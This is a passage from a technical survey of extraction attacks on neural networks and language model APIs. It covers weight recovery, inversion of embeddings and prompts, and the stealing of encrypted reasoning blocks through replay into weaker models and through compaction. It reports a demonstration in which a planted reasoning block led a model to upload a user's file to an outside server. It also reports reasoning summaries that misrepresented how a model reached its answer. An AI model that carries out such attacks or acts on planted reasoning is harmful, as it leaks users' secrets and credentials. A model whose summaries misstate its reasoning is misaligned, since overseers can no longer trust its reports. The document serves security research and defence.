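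*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2023) showed how to find the signs without guessing. One technique changes the input to move the target neuron's value as much as possible, then measures the effect on the output. ReLU blocks the change if the neuron is inactive, so the size of the effect is evidence of the sign. Another technique solves linear equations built from the observed slopes, and a third uses second derivatives to find all the signs in the last hidden layer at once. The team demonstrated sign recovery on a classifier for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each and ten output classes.

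Complete extraction of trained networks took longer to achieve. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Foerster and colleagues found neurons whose signs remained hard to determine however many measurements they took. A group led by Liu (not the Liu who compared commercial APIs) then extended practical extraction from three hidden layers to eight. All these attacks assume the attacker sees the network's exact output scores.

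### Attacks that see only the predicted label

Many classifiers return only a label. An attacker can still find the border between labels, and neurons leave kinks in it too. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x and y, and answers "dog" when y is greater than 2 · ReLU(3x − 6) and "cat" otherwise. For any fixed x, the attacker can find the border by repeatedly halving an interval of y. The border lies at y = 0 when x is 0 or 1, at y = 6 when x is 3 and at y = 12 when x is 4. It bends at x = 2, where the neuron switches.

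In a larger network, the attacker collects many such bends, works out which ones belong to the same neuron, and combines them to recover that neuron's weights up to sign. At the Eurocrypt conference in 2025, Carlini and a different set of co-authors presented an attack of this kind in which the number of queries and the computing time both grow polynomially. According to Chen and colleagues, the experiments used direct access to the target's gradients or to the identity of its neurons, and left out the time needed to sort the bends. The 2025 paper estimated that sorting a million bends in the obvious way would take weeks.

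Ito, Miura and Todo raised a more basic objection in October 2025, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* They pointed out that the attack has to observe each neuron switching, and some neurons almost never switch. Take a second-layer neuron that computes ReLU(u + v + 1), where u and v are the outputs of first-layer neurons. Since ReLU never produces negative numbers, u + v + 1 is always at least 1. The neuron stays active whatever the attacker submits, so it never produces a kink.

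An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, because it contributes nothing to the output. An always-active neuron contributes to every later layer, so an attacker who ignores it gets those layers wrong. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found no such neurons in their network, and Carlini's 2025 group described them as rare. In trained networks with high accuracy, however, Ito and colleagues found neurons that needed exponentially more queries to switch as the networks became deeper, and a single one can stop the attack.

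Their remedy, cross-layer extraction, infers the missing weights from kinks in the next layer. If a third-layer neuron doubles the value u + v + 1 and subtracts 8, it computes ReLU(2u + 2v − 6). It switches at u + v = 3, and the kink there shows how the always-active neuron combines u and v. The recovered network may differ from the original on inputs that make a supposedly always-active neuron switch off, but such inputs are exponentially rare. The objection therefore holds against exact recovery by the 2025 method, but an attacker who only wants matching answers can mostly work around it.

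Papers from August and September 2026 dealt with the other practical obstacles. Chen and colleagues made the sorting faster by estimating a neuron's weight direction from each bend and grouping the bends whose estimates were nearly parallel. Sorting 2,000 bends took about a minute, compared with 847 hours for the 2025 method.

Two groups then found similar ways to read the signs from bends already collected. In the cat-and-dog example, a line perpendicular to the flat part of the border points along y. A line perpendicular to the steep part points mostly along x, the direction of the neuron's weight, so the steep part is the side where the neuron is active. In a larger network the other neurons tilt both parts, so one bend is only weak evidence and the attacker has to take a vote among many. The 2025 method follows the border until a neuron in a later layer switches. On one network, 61% of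 its individual votes were correct, against 69% for Tang and colleagues' method. Tang's group combined the votes with a system of equations to determine every sign.

These label-only attacks still need a great many queries:

| Target network | Part recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 neurons (Chen and colleagues) | First hidden layer, up to sign | 21 million |
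| The same network | Second hidden layer, up to sign | 1.8 billion |
| The same network | 26 of the 64 neurons in the third hidden layer, up to sign | 4.9 billion |
| LeNet-5, a small image classifier (Chen and colleagues) | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| 64 inputs, hidden layers of 96, 96, 96 and 32 neurons (Tang and colleagues) | All 320 signs | 440 million |
| 192 inputs, eight hidden layers of 64 neurons (Tang and colleagues) | All 512 signs | 2.4 billion (estimate) |

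LeNet-5's convolutional layers contain only about 2,550 weights, so the attack used roughly 800,000 queries per weight. Both sign-recovery results also assume that the attacker already has the earlier layers and the unsigned weights of the layer under attack. For the larger network, Tang's group calculated the directions of the border from the model's parameters and estimated how many queries a real attacker would need.

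Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack without inside access on trained networks. The targets had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs made of random numbers, which does not directly show how often they would agree on real pictures. Tested on its own, the sign-recovery step got 506 of 510 signs right in a wider network with layers of 128 neurons.

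### Using curvature when there are no kinks

The feed-forward network holds about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer. It processes the vector at each position after the attention step. In its basic form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix W₁, applies an activation function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W₂. The activation is usually a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU, which resembles ReLU with the corner rounded off, so an attacker has no kink to find. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) extended the geometric attacks to many such functions by exploiting the fact that they are nearly straight outside a narrow curved region.

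Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, instead measure the curvature itself. Suppose a neuron applies a smooth function to 3x + 4y. Its second derivatives with respect to the two inputs form a matrix called the Hessian, which is some number times

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **x** | 9 | 12 |
| **y** | 12 | 16 |

The entries are the products 3 × 3, 3 × 4 and 4 × 4. Each row is a multiple of (3, 4), so the matrix reveals the direction of the neuron's weights, but not their overall sign, because (−3, −4) gives the same products.

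A feed-forward network with many neurons produces a weighted sum of such matrices, one for each neuron, and each output coordinate weights them differently. The attacker measures several of these sums and searches for one set of directions that explains them all. This would not work for ReLU, because its curvature is zero everywhere except at the kinks.

The attacker estimates the second derivatives by making small changes to the input. For an input with d coordinates, this takes one query at the starting point, two for each coordinate and four for each pair of coordinates, or 2d² + 1 in total. Hasan and Vassilev attacked feed-forward networks with 128 hidden neurons and 64 inputs, so they needed 8,193 queries. Each query returns a whole output vector, so the same queries give the Hessian of every output coordinate. From these Hessians, they computed 16 mixtures (the "projected Hessians")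 without further queries. Measuring each mixture separately would have taken 131,088 queries.

They ran the attack on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and compared the recovered directions with the true ones. The average alignment was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, ignoring sign. Two random directions in 64 dimensions would average about 0.1, so the attack clearly found the right structure. But an alignment of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, which is much less exact than the attacks on ReLU networks.

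Hasan and Vassilev then kept these directions fixed, fitted the remaining parameters with additional queries, and put the copied feed-forward network back into the classifier. The modified classifier gave the same answer as the original on more than 92% of images, but all its other components were still the original ones. They also note that a substitute can reach high agreement without having the right internal directions, so the alignment scores are better evidence of weight recovery than the 92%.

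Rounding the outputs or adding noise protected the weights only while the attacker kept the same settings. A small change to the input produces a small change in the output, which noise can hide. A larger change stands out from the noise but measures the curvature less accurately. When the attacker adjusted the size of the input change, the average alignment recovered to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise.

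### Extracting a complete transformer block

Attention is easy to recover in its simplest form. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention head, meaning one set of attention weights, that returns one number. If each token is a single number instead of a vector, the head has just two parameters: v, which multiplies the tokens, and w, which sets how strongly they attend to each other. When an attacker submits only one token, all the attention goes to it, so the output is v times that token. If the token is 1 and the output is 4, then v = 4.

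Next the attacker submits the tokens 2 and 1. If a is the share of attention on the first token, the output is 4 × (2a + (1 − a)), or 4 × (1 + a). An output of 7 means a = 0.75. The softmax formula gives a = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) for these two tokens, so w is ln 3, or about 1.10. For vectors of length d, the same method takes about d² queries.

Real transformers add together the results of several heads. Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that the parameters of such a system are not always recoverable, because different settings can give identical outputs for every input. An attack on several heads therefore needs further assumptions about the weights.

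Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, made such assumptions and attacked a complete block. It contains attention with up to eight heads, a feed-forward network, and a normalisation step before each. Residual connections add the input of each part to its output. The attacker knows this design, submits a sequence of vectors and sees only the block's output at the last position. The attack has four stages:

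1. The attacker ends the sequence with a vector of zeros. Every attention score is then zero, so each position gets equal attention and the unknown scores drop out. The attacker repeats one vector a varying number of times in the rest of the sequence, which changes the length of the attention output but not its direction. Normalisation removes most of that change before the feed-forward network, while the residual connection passes it on. The attacker can therefore read the heads' combined effect from the block's output.
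2. The attacker submits sequences of one vector. The whole of the attention goes to that vector, so the attacker can calculate the attention output from the first stage and subtract it. What remains is a set of inputs and outputs for the feed-forward network alone, which the attacker uses to recover its weights.
3. The attacker submits each sequence together with its exact negative. Reversing every vector leaves the attention scores unchanged, because each score multiplies two vectors, but it reverses the attention output. With the feed-forward network already known, the two answers let the attacker work back to the attention output. Specially constructed sequences then separate the heads.
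4. The attacker adjusts all the recovered weights together until the copy's outputs match those of the real block as closely as possible.

The largest block had 1,049,088 parameters and vectors of length 256. Across the two designs tested at that vector length, the attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per parameter. It could use fewer queries than there were parameters because each answer contains 256 numbers. In the runs that used the fewest queries on the largest block, the attacker received about 65 numbers for every parameter.

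Accuracy depended mainly on the number format in which the target did its arithmetic. Zheng's group tested four formats, and all 72 runs succeeded:

| Number format | Bits per number | Largest error in the block's output, all runs | Largest error in any feed-forward neuron, 788,224-parameter ReLU block |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| FP32 | 32 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
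| FP16 | 16 | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| BF16 | 16 | 0.82% | 3.1% |

The errors are relative to the size of the true values. BF16 keeps fewer significant digits than FP16 in exchange for a wider range. An attacker who uses more precise arithmetic cannot restore digits that the target has rounded away. Even so, the copies stayed within 1% of the original output in every format.

The targets had random weights, so the experiments do not show that the method works on trained blocks, whose weights may be less evenly spread. The block also had no positional encoding, which language models normally use to represent word order. Zheng's group lists trained blocks, positional encoding and attacks on several blocks in sequence as future work.

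According to Zheng and colleagues, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*, published by Lin and colleagues in November 2026, makes progress on recovering several layers. Its method separates the layers by changing the scale of the inputs, and it handles normalisation, residual connections and a known positional encoding. The targets were small synthetic models that calculated with 128-bit numbers, and the attacker saw the final internal vector at every position. Stacking layers is therefore not an absolute barrier to extraction, but this attacker had far more precise information than any customer of a commercial model has.

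### Research oracles and real APIs

The attacks described so far differ from a commercial language model's API in both what the attacker can submit and what comes back:

| Setting | What the attacker submits | What comes back | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack (Ito and colleagues) | Any real numbers | Predicted label | Trained classifiers with layers of 16 neurons |
| Curvature attack (Hasan and Vassilev) | Any vector, sent directly to one feed-forward network | That network's exact or slightly altered output vector | One component of a trained vision transformer |
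| Block extraction (Zheng and colleagues) | Any sequence of vectors, within limits on length | Output vector at the last position | One block with random weights |
| Commercial API | Tokens | Text, sometimes with a few logprobs | A whole trained language model |

The restriction to tokens is a serious obstacle. The curvature attack changes one or two coordinates of a vector by a small amount. An API customer can only replace one token with another, which generally changes all the coordinates at once. The customer also doesn't know how much each coordinate changes, because the provider keeps the token vectors secret. The attack on a full block needs a vector of zeros and the exact negative of every vector it submits, which a model's vocabulary would contain only by coincidence.

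On the output side, the final-layer attack could once have provided the last hidden state, up to a change of coordinates, which is part of what is missing. But that vector has passed through every block of the model, whereas Hasan and Vassilev observe a single component directly. Newer APIs that return only text do not provide even that vector.

The number of queries is a smaller obstacle. With a hidden dimension of 4,096, as in the smallest LLaMA model, the curvature attack's formula gives about 34 million queries for one set of measurements. Carlini's group estimated that recovering GPT-3.5's final layer, which takes even more queries, would cost at most $8,000. If a service accepted arbitrary vectors and returned raw ones, a determined attacker could probably afford the queries. The computation afterwards might still be too difficult, since nobody in these papers has attempted it at that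 size.

Hasan and Vassilev suggest that such access could arise when a provider splits a model between machines or lets other programs call one component separately. A company that does this should treat the connection between the parts as sensitive, even if the weights are never sent over it. None of these papers recovers an inner layer of a commercial language model through its ordinary API.

### Weights that no output depends on

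Khilar argues that weights below the final layer can be impossible to determine from a network's outputs, whatever technique is used. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(3x + 4y − 6), but y is zero for every input the network can receive. The 4 could then be any number without changing an output. If y always equals x instead, the neuron computes ReLU(7x − 6), and outsiders can learn that the two weights add up to 7 but not what each one is.

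Khilar built a toy model in which this happens on a larger scale. The vectors entering a lower layer have 64 coordinates but lie in a space of only 8 dimensions. The layer's first matrix has 32 rows of 64 numbers, or 2,048 parameters. Only its effect on those 8 dimensions matters, so 1,792 of the parameters are free to change. Khilar changed them substantially, and the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. Outsiders could not determine the number of neurons either, because adding two that cancel each other out does not change the outputs.

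Hasan and Vassilev can recover weight directions in a lower layer because their attacker may submit vectors pointing in any of the 64 directions. This is like choosing y freely in the example above, which immediately reveals the 4. Khilar's observer sees only the results of inputs confined to 8 dimensions. The findings are compatible because what an attacker can learn depends on which inputs can reach the layer. The same limit explains the always-active neurons in label-only attacks, and Zheng's group excludes ReLU neurons that no permitted input can switch.

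The figure of 1,792 out of 2,048 comes from Khilar's choice of 8 dimensions and should not be applied to commercial models. The vectors from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could easily span all of a model's hidden dimensions, and this kind of freedom would then be much smaller. Khilar leaves open whether a similar limit holds for realistic architectures.

Like the symmetries described earlier, this limit offers little protection against copying. An attacker can give the 1,792 undetermined numbers any values, and the resulting layer will have different weights from the original but behave identically on every input the model can receive.

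## Recovering activations and hidden reasoning

A model's activations and any reasoning it writes before answering can contain what a user typed or instructions that a developer wanted to keep private. Recovering activations takes some mathematics, while researchers recovered hidden reasoning mostly by exploiting how providers' APIs handled it.

### From logits back to the hidden state

An attacker who knows the final matrix W can run the model's last step backwards. The relation z = W · g supplies one equation for every token in the vocabulary and has only h unknowns, so the attacker can solve it for the hidden state g by least squares:

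g = (Wᵀ · W)⁻¹ · Wᵀ · z

In the toy model used earlier, the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). If the logits are (2, 1, 3, 1), the first two rows give g = (2, 1), and the other two are consistent with it.

Logprobs work almost as well, because subtracting one from another again removes the unknown softmax total. The third logprob minus the first is (g₁ + g₂) − g₁ = g₂, which is 1 here. The second minus the first is g₂ − g₁, which is −1, so g₁ is 2. In a full-sized model, h + 1 suitable logprobs determine all h coordinates.

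An attacker who extracted W from the model's outputs has only W · G, and therefore recovers G⁻¹ · g instead of g. This barely matters for reading text, because G distorts every hidden state in the same way and a program trained on enough examples can learn to allow for it. The number of logprobs matters much more, because twenty logprobs give only 19 differences, far too few to solve for several thousand coordinates.

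### Reading text from an embedding

Researchers first recovered whole passages of text from embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a passage. Search systems compare embeddings to find passages with similar meanings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues turned embeddings back into text by repeated guessing. One model makes a first guess from the target embedding. The attacker then computes the embedding of that guess, and a second model compares it with the target and rewrites the text to bring the two closer.

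After many rounds of correction, the method reproduced 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It did worse on longer passages, reproducing fewer than one in ten exactly at 128 tokens with an OpenAI embedding model. But an imperfect copy can still reveal a lot. On short extracts from clinical notes, the method recovered 89% of patients' full names while reproducing only 26% of the extracts exactly. The attacker needs to query the same embedding model, both to train the two correcting models and to check each guess.

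Jha, Zhang and colleagues removed that requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). Their attacker has a collection of vectors from an unknown embedding model, but not the model or any of the original texts. The attacker trains a translator to convert these vectors into those of a familiar model. Training requires the translated vectors to be statistically indistinguishable from the familiar model's own, and requires that translating a vector there and back recovers the original. This works only if different embedding models arrange meanings in similar ways, which they evidently do to a large extent. The translated vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

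The attacker can then apply an inversion method built for the familiar model. For the best pairs of models, the recovered text revealed some information about as many as 80% of the emails in a collection from the energy company Enron. Keeping the embedding model secret is a weak defence, even though revealing some information is a looser standard than exact recovery and the attacker needs many vectors to train the translator.

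### Inferring prompts from probabilities

Output probabilities also contain information about the prompt. After "The opposite of hot is", "cold" is likely, but the probabilities of thousands of unlikely words also differ slightly from what they would be after another prompt. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from these differences. Given Llama 2 7B's probabilities for every possible next token, it exactly recovered 27% of prompts, which were up to 64 tokens long. The natural target is a hidden prompt that a developer places before the user's text.

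Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues improved on this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). Because of the final layer's geometry, a complete set of logprobs contains only about h independent numbers, so they could compress each set to that size without losing information. This let them use the probabilities from many successive output tokens instead of one. Later tokens help because part of a prompt often doesn't affect the answer until several words in. The rate of exact recovery was 2 to 3.5 times that of earlier methods, and in one test it rose from 17% to 60%.

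Both methods require far more probabilities than the main commercial APIs now return. When logit bias still affected the logprobs, a patient attacker could collect the missing ones by the method described earlier.

### Why a hidden state determines its prompt

These attacks rely on trained guessing and often fail. However, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (October 2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that standard transformer language models are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different hidden states at the last token. That hidden state therefore contains enough information to identify the prompt.

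"Almost surely" means with probability one. Suppose a model had a single weight w, and two prompts produced the hidden states 2w and w². These would be equal only if w were 0 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of being exactly either value. The proof extends this reasoning to real transformers, whose hidden states are smooth functions of the weights, and shows that a finite number of training steps does not move the weights to values at which different prompts produce the same hidden state. It covers smooth activation functions such as GELU but not ReLU.

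The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also ran about 100,000 prompts through several open models and made billions of pairwise comparisons between the hidden states. They found no two that matched.

They also gave an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the prompt one token at a time. This works because the hidden state at each position in these models depends only on the tokens up to that point. The attacker tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first hidden state, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this takes at most about a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts would mean searching 50,257²⁰ combinations. SipIt uses gradients to try the likelier tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts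 exactly, averaging about half a minute each.

SipIt needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position in some layer. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, but it doesn't provide a fast way to find that prompt. Someone who intercepts vectors from a closed model therefore has to use a trained inverter. If the model is open-weight or its weights have leaked, someone with a full set of hidden states can recover the exact text.

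### Where internal vectors leave the server

Internal vectors are often shared more widely than the weights. Many companies keep embeddings of their documents in a vector database, which another firm may run. A thief who copies the database gets the vectors even if the documents are stored elsewhere.

In split inference, a phone or an office computer runs the first few layers and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. The raw text never leaves the device, but the server's operator usually has the weights of the first layers too and receives the hidden state at every position. With both, the operator can use SipIt to recover the text.

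Caches are a third way internal states can leak. A server saves the attention step's "keys" and "values" for text it has already processed, to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Some systems move these saved vectors between machines or share them between requests. In the first layer, a key depends only on the token and its position, so an attacker with the weights can compute the key for every token in the vocabulary (32,000 in the 2023 LLaMA models) and match each saved key to its token.

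Adding random noise to the vectors partly helps. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues found that a small amount of noise damaged their reconstructions much more than it damaged search results. But an attacker who compares a vector with a list of candidates can still pick the nearest one, so the noise has to be large enough to make neighbouring candidates hard to tell apart.

### Why providers send out encrypted reasoning

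Hidden reasoning is ordinary text, so anyone who obtains it can usually read it. Providers conceal it largely because rivals could train on it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranks such training among the most urgent forms of distillation in its report *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all send customers the reasoning in encrypted form.

Providers return encrypted reasoning to customers because in many API applications the server keeps no record of the conversation, so the customer's program sends all of it with each request. Suppose a model asks the program to look up a flight, and the program returns a list of departures. To continue sensibly, the model needs the reasoning that led to the request. The provider could store that reasoning, but storage costs money, and some customers choose a mode in which the provider retains nothing. Instead,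 the provider sends the reasoning as an encrypted block to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next request. The server then decrypts the block and puts the text back in the model's context.

The encryption also protects the block from tampering. Alongside the scrambled text, the server includes a short code, called a tag, that it computes from the block with a secret key. If anyone changes the block, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects it. When the cryptographer Matthew Green tested this in May 2026, every altered block produced an error, as he reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026).

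Green could, however, replay unaltered blocks in a different session, and even from a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked with different models. Green inferred that each provider was probably using one key for all its customers. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number reappeared in a new session on another account after Green moved the encrypted block there. But when a model had been told to keep something secret, it mostly did so after a replay too, and Green found no reliable way to extract the contents.

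OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the report. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought both companies should still stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before anyone found a serious use for the flaw.

### Decoding one model's reasoning with another

Within weeks, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found a serious use, which they describe in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. They took encrypted reasoning blocks from strong models and gave them to weaker models from the same provider. Developers train their strongest models to refuse to reveal their reasoning, but the weaker models often lacked that training, so the researchers could get them to copy out the text that the server had just decrypted. The attack didn't require breaking the encryption or overcoming the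 strong models' refusals.

In early July 2026, when the group ran its tests, almost any Claude model could process any other's reasoning blocks. The exception was Claude Fable 5, whose blocks worked only with Fable 5. All the Gemini models tested accepted each other's blocks. OpenAI was stricter, but its GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from every earlier generation and from one another. The group used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Robotics 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna as decoders. Luna was the hardest to use because it had stronger safeguards than the other two.

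Panfilov and colleagues had no original text to compare with the decoded text, so they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens each API reports charging for. They did this on 120 programming problems per model. They reported a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the decoded texts were within 5% of the original length. The decoded texts were also about five times as long as the summaries customers see.

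A matching length makes it very unlikely that the decoder left out large parts or wrote its own summary. It doesn't prove that every word is right, since the weaker model could have replaced a passage with another of the same length. The decoded text also contained working details, such as access keys, that a weaker model could hardly have invented.

Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 blocks of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720 at Haiku 4.5's standard prices. An attacker who collected blocks that other people had already published would not have to query the strong model, so a provider monitoring that model for suspicious requests would not detect the attack.

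### Personal data in published blocks

Developers often publish records of what their AI agents did, for example to let others reproduce an experiment. Many developers left the encrypted blocks in these records. Panfilov's group collected 6,708 such records from GitHub and Hugging Face, decoded 315,320 blocks from them, and used a language model to label any private information.

| What the paper counts | Number |
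|---|---|
| Blocks with at least one private item | 1,028 (0.3%) |
| Records with at least one real sensitive item | 328 (4.9%) |
| Items of personal information, and credentials, as given in the abstract | 367 and 182 |
| Distinct items in genuine user sessions | 704 |
| Distinct items in all three categories, benchmark tests included | 912 |

The totals differ because the abstract's two figures, which add up to 549, cover personal information and credentials, while the 912 spans three categories. The 912 also includes benchmark tests, in which researchers give an agent an invented person's name, passport and payment card. The figures for genuine sessions are a better measure of the harm to real people. They include 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. A language model labelled these items, so some may be mistakes.

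Of the 704 items from genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Some may have come from an agent's stored memory of earlier sessions, and others may have stayed in the encrypted block after the developer deleted them from the visible text. Cleanup was also a common cause of leaks. When a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a project before publication, the model listed them in its hidden reasoning to keep track of what to remove. The user could then publish the cleaned project with the secrets still in the record in encrypted form.

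An attacker could also use a block to plant instructions. In one demonstration, the researchers got a small model to write reasoning that favoured copying PowerPoint files to an outside server. They gave the encrypted block to GPT-5.6 Sol and asked it for a script to add a slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the file. The model treated the planted block as its own earlier reasoning, and nothing in the visible conversation would have warned the victim.

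### Binding a block to its conversation

The tag on a block proved that the provider had produced it, but not for which account or at what point in which session. Panfilov and colleagues proposed computing the tag from the encrypted text together with the account, the session number and a hash of the preceding block, which is a short fingerprint that changes if that block does. If Bob finds a block from Alice's session in a public record and submits it in his own session, the server recomputes the tag with Bob's details, gets a different result and rejects the block before it reaches any model.

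Leaving out some random values, the proposed label for each new block is

label(n + 1) = H(user, session, H(block n))

where H is the hash function. Every block therefore depends on its predecessor, and an attacker can't lift one out and use it alone. Panfilov's group decided against including the complete transcript, because customers have legitimate reasons to change it. They may branch a conversation, shorten its early part or hand it to a cheaper model.

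This still lets an attacker replay a whole conversation in order and switch to a weaker model at the end. So the provider also has to restrict which models may read a block, and retire its old keys, because rules for new blocks don't protect the thousands already published. It would be simpler to keep the reasoning on the server and send the customer only a random reference number, but then the provider would have to store the reasoning, which encrypted blocks were meant to avoid.

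The providers acted on the group's report, and by August 2026 the published attack no longer worked. Claude Platform Docs' *Preserved thinking* describes Anthropic's present rules. From Claude Fable 5.1 on, each model can read its own reasoning and that of a fixed set of other models. Fable 5.1 can read a block from the older Claude Opus 5, but Opus 5 cannot read one from Fable 5.1, which prevents attackers from using a weak model to read a strong model's reasoning. On Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, a second check makes a block invalid if anything before it in the conversation has changed. Anthropic applies that check by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Owners of older accounts have to switch it on, presumably because it would break some existing programs.

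Even perfect binding cannot fully hide the reasoning, because the server must decrypt it for the model to use in the original conversation, where a customer can ask the model to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" at best. With binding, the attacker must get the strong model itself to reveal the reasoning, despite its training to refuse and whatever monitoring the provider runs on it. Someone who merely found another person's encrypted block can no longer use a model to recover its contents.

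Encryption also doesn't conceal how long the reasoning is. Green gave a model a secret eight-bit number and told it not to reveal the number. Green then asked it to do a long calculation if a particular bit was 1 and a short one if it was 0, without showing the result. The visible answers were the same, but the lengths of the encrypted blocks and the response times differed. With ten trials per bit, the differences were clear enough to recover the number. Green saw no way to fix this by improving the encryption, because the leak comes from the amount of computation.

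### The compaction flaw

OpenAI's August repair was narrower than full binding. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes a bypass that researchers at the security company Xint found the same month. The bypass used compaction, a service that shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it at lower cost. A model writes the shortened version, and OpenAI returns it to the customer as another encrypted block.

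The repair stopped one model's reasoning from being passed to a different model. Compaction ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning, so the check allowed it. Customers could also influence the shortened version that compaction produced and get the reasoning written into it. OpenAI had not applied the same restriction to the compacted blocks, so the researchers could pass them to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, older models that readily repeated the contents.

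OpenAI paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on October 23, 2026, without disclosing how the fix works. Xint published its account three days later. OpenAI had already reported on September 30, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, that it had stopped an organised attempt by other people to extract the same protected reasoning. That attempt began in the first week of July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

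OpenAI described a more thorough repair on November 20, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), GPT-6.2 ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards it if an earlier message changes. OpenAI also prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. In the company's own tests, six AI models played the attacker and adapted their approach to the responses they got:

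| Target of the attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra, with its original defences | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, after the August repair, so a success rate of 54% suggests that the repair left much of the vulnerability in place. The improvement since then can't be credited to binding alone, because between the two tests OpenAI also changed the model, trained it to refuse more reliably and added filters. Binding does little against attacks on the current question, where the model must have the reasoning in its context. A rate of 0.9% is low, but an attacker with thousands of accounts can make many attempts.

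The repairs hurt honest customers whose programs shorten old messages or update their instructions midway through a conversation. These programs now lose the reasoning that followed the change, and the model has to redo it. 日本時事新聞 notes that this adds cost and delay and can make answers worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the end of a conversation without editing what came before, or to use its compaction service.

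### Whether to hide reasoning at all

Hiding reasoning can serve safety as well as commercial interests. Panfilov's group asked Claude Opus 4.8 how manufacturers could make cars harder to steal. Its answer was harmless, but its decoded reasoning went through the weaknesses that thieves exploit. A model may need to consider such things to give a good answer or recognise a bad request. If customers could read everything, the developer would be under pressure to train the reasoning to look harmless, and the model might then stop writing down the thoughts that a monitor most needs to see. Hiding the reasoning from customers lets the developer avoid training the reasoning this way and still read it.

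Critics reply that customers also monitor the models. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that an autonomous agent's reasoning often gives the first sign that it is going wrong, and that people who can't see it will take longer to stop a destructive action. Customers also pay for the reasoning tokens. *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026), by the software company Earendil, objects that hidden reasoning makes customers dependent on one provider. Its test is whether a customer can export a conversation, cancel the account and continue with another provider. A record full of blocks that only the first provider can decrypt fails this test.

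Summaries are supposed to give customers some of the information they lose when a model's reasoning is hidden, but Panfilov and colleagues found many that misrepresented the reasoning. On one mathematics competition problem, the summary showed Claude Opus 4.8 working step by step towards a solution. In the decoded text, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before trying to solve it. Full access would not always help either, because some of the GPT-5 reasoning that the group decoded was so compressed and garbled that a reader could barely follow it.

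The privacy leaks are a reason to stop handing out encrypted blocks of reasoning more than a reason to stop keeping the reasoning secret. A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, or delete it after each answer, as some models allow. Either would keep passwords out of published records without showing the reasoning to rivals. But storing it on the server would make customers even more dependent on the provider, which is Earendil's complaint, and deleting it would leave the model without its earlier work.

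Panfilov and colleagues think that open access would be preferable if safety were the only concern, because many users would notice more than a few specialists inside a company. They suggest that providers consider dropping the encryption for older models, whose reasoning is presumably worth less to competitors. Outside researchers would then have material to study, but the newest and most capable models, where oversight matters most, would stay closed.

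## Leaks and theft from the machines that run the model

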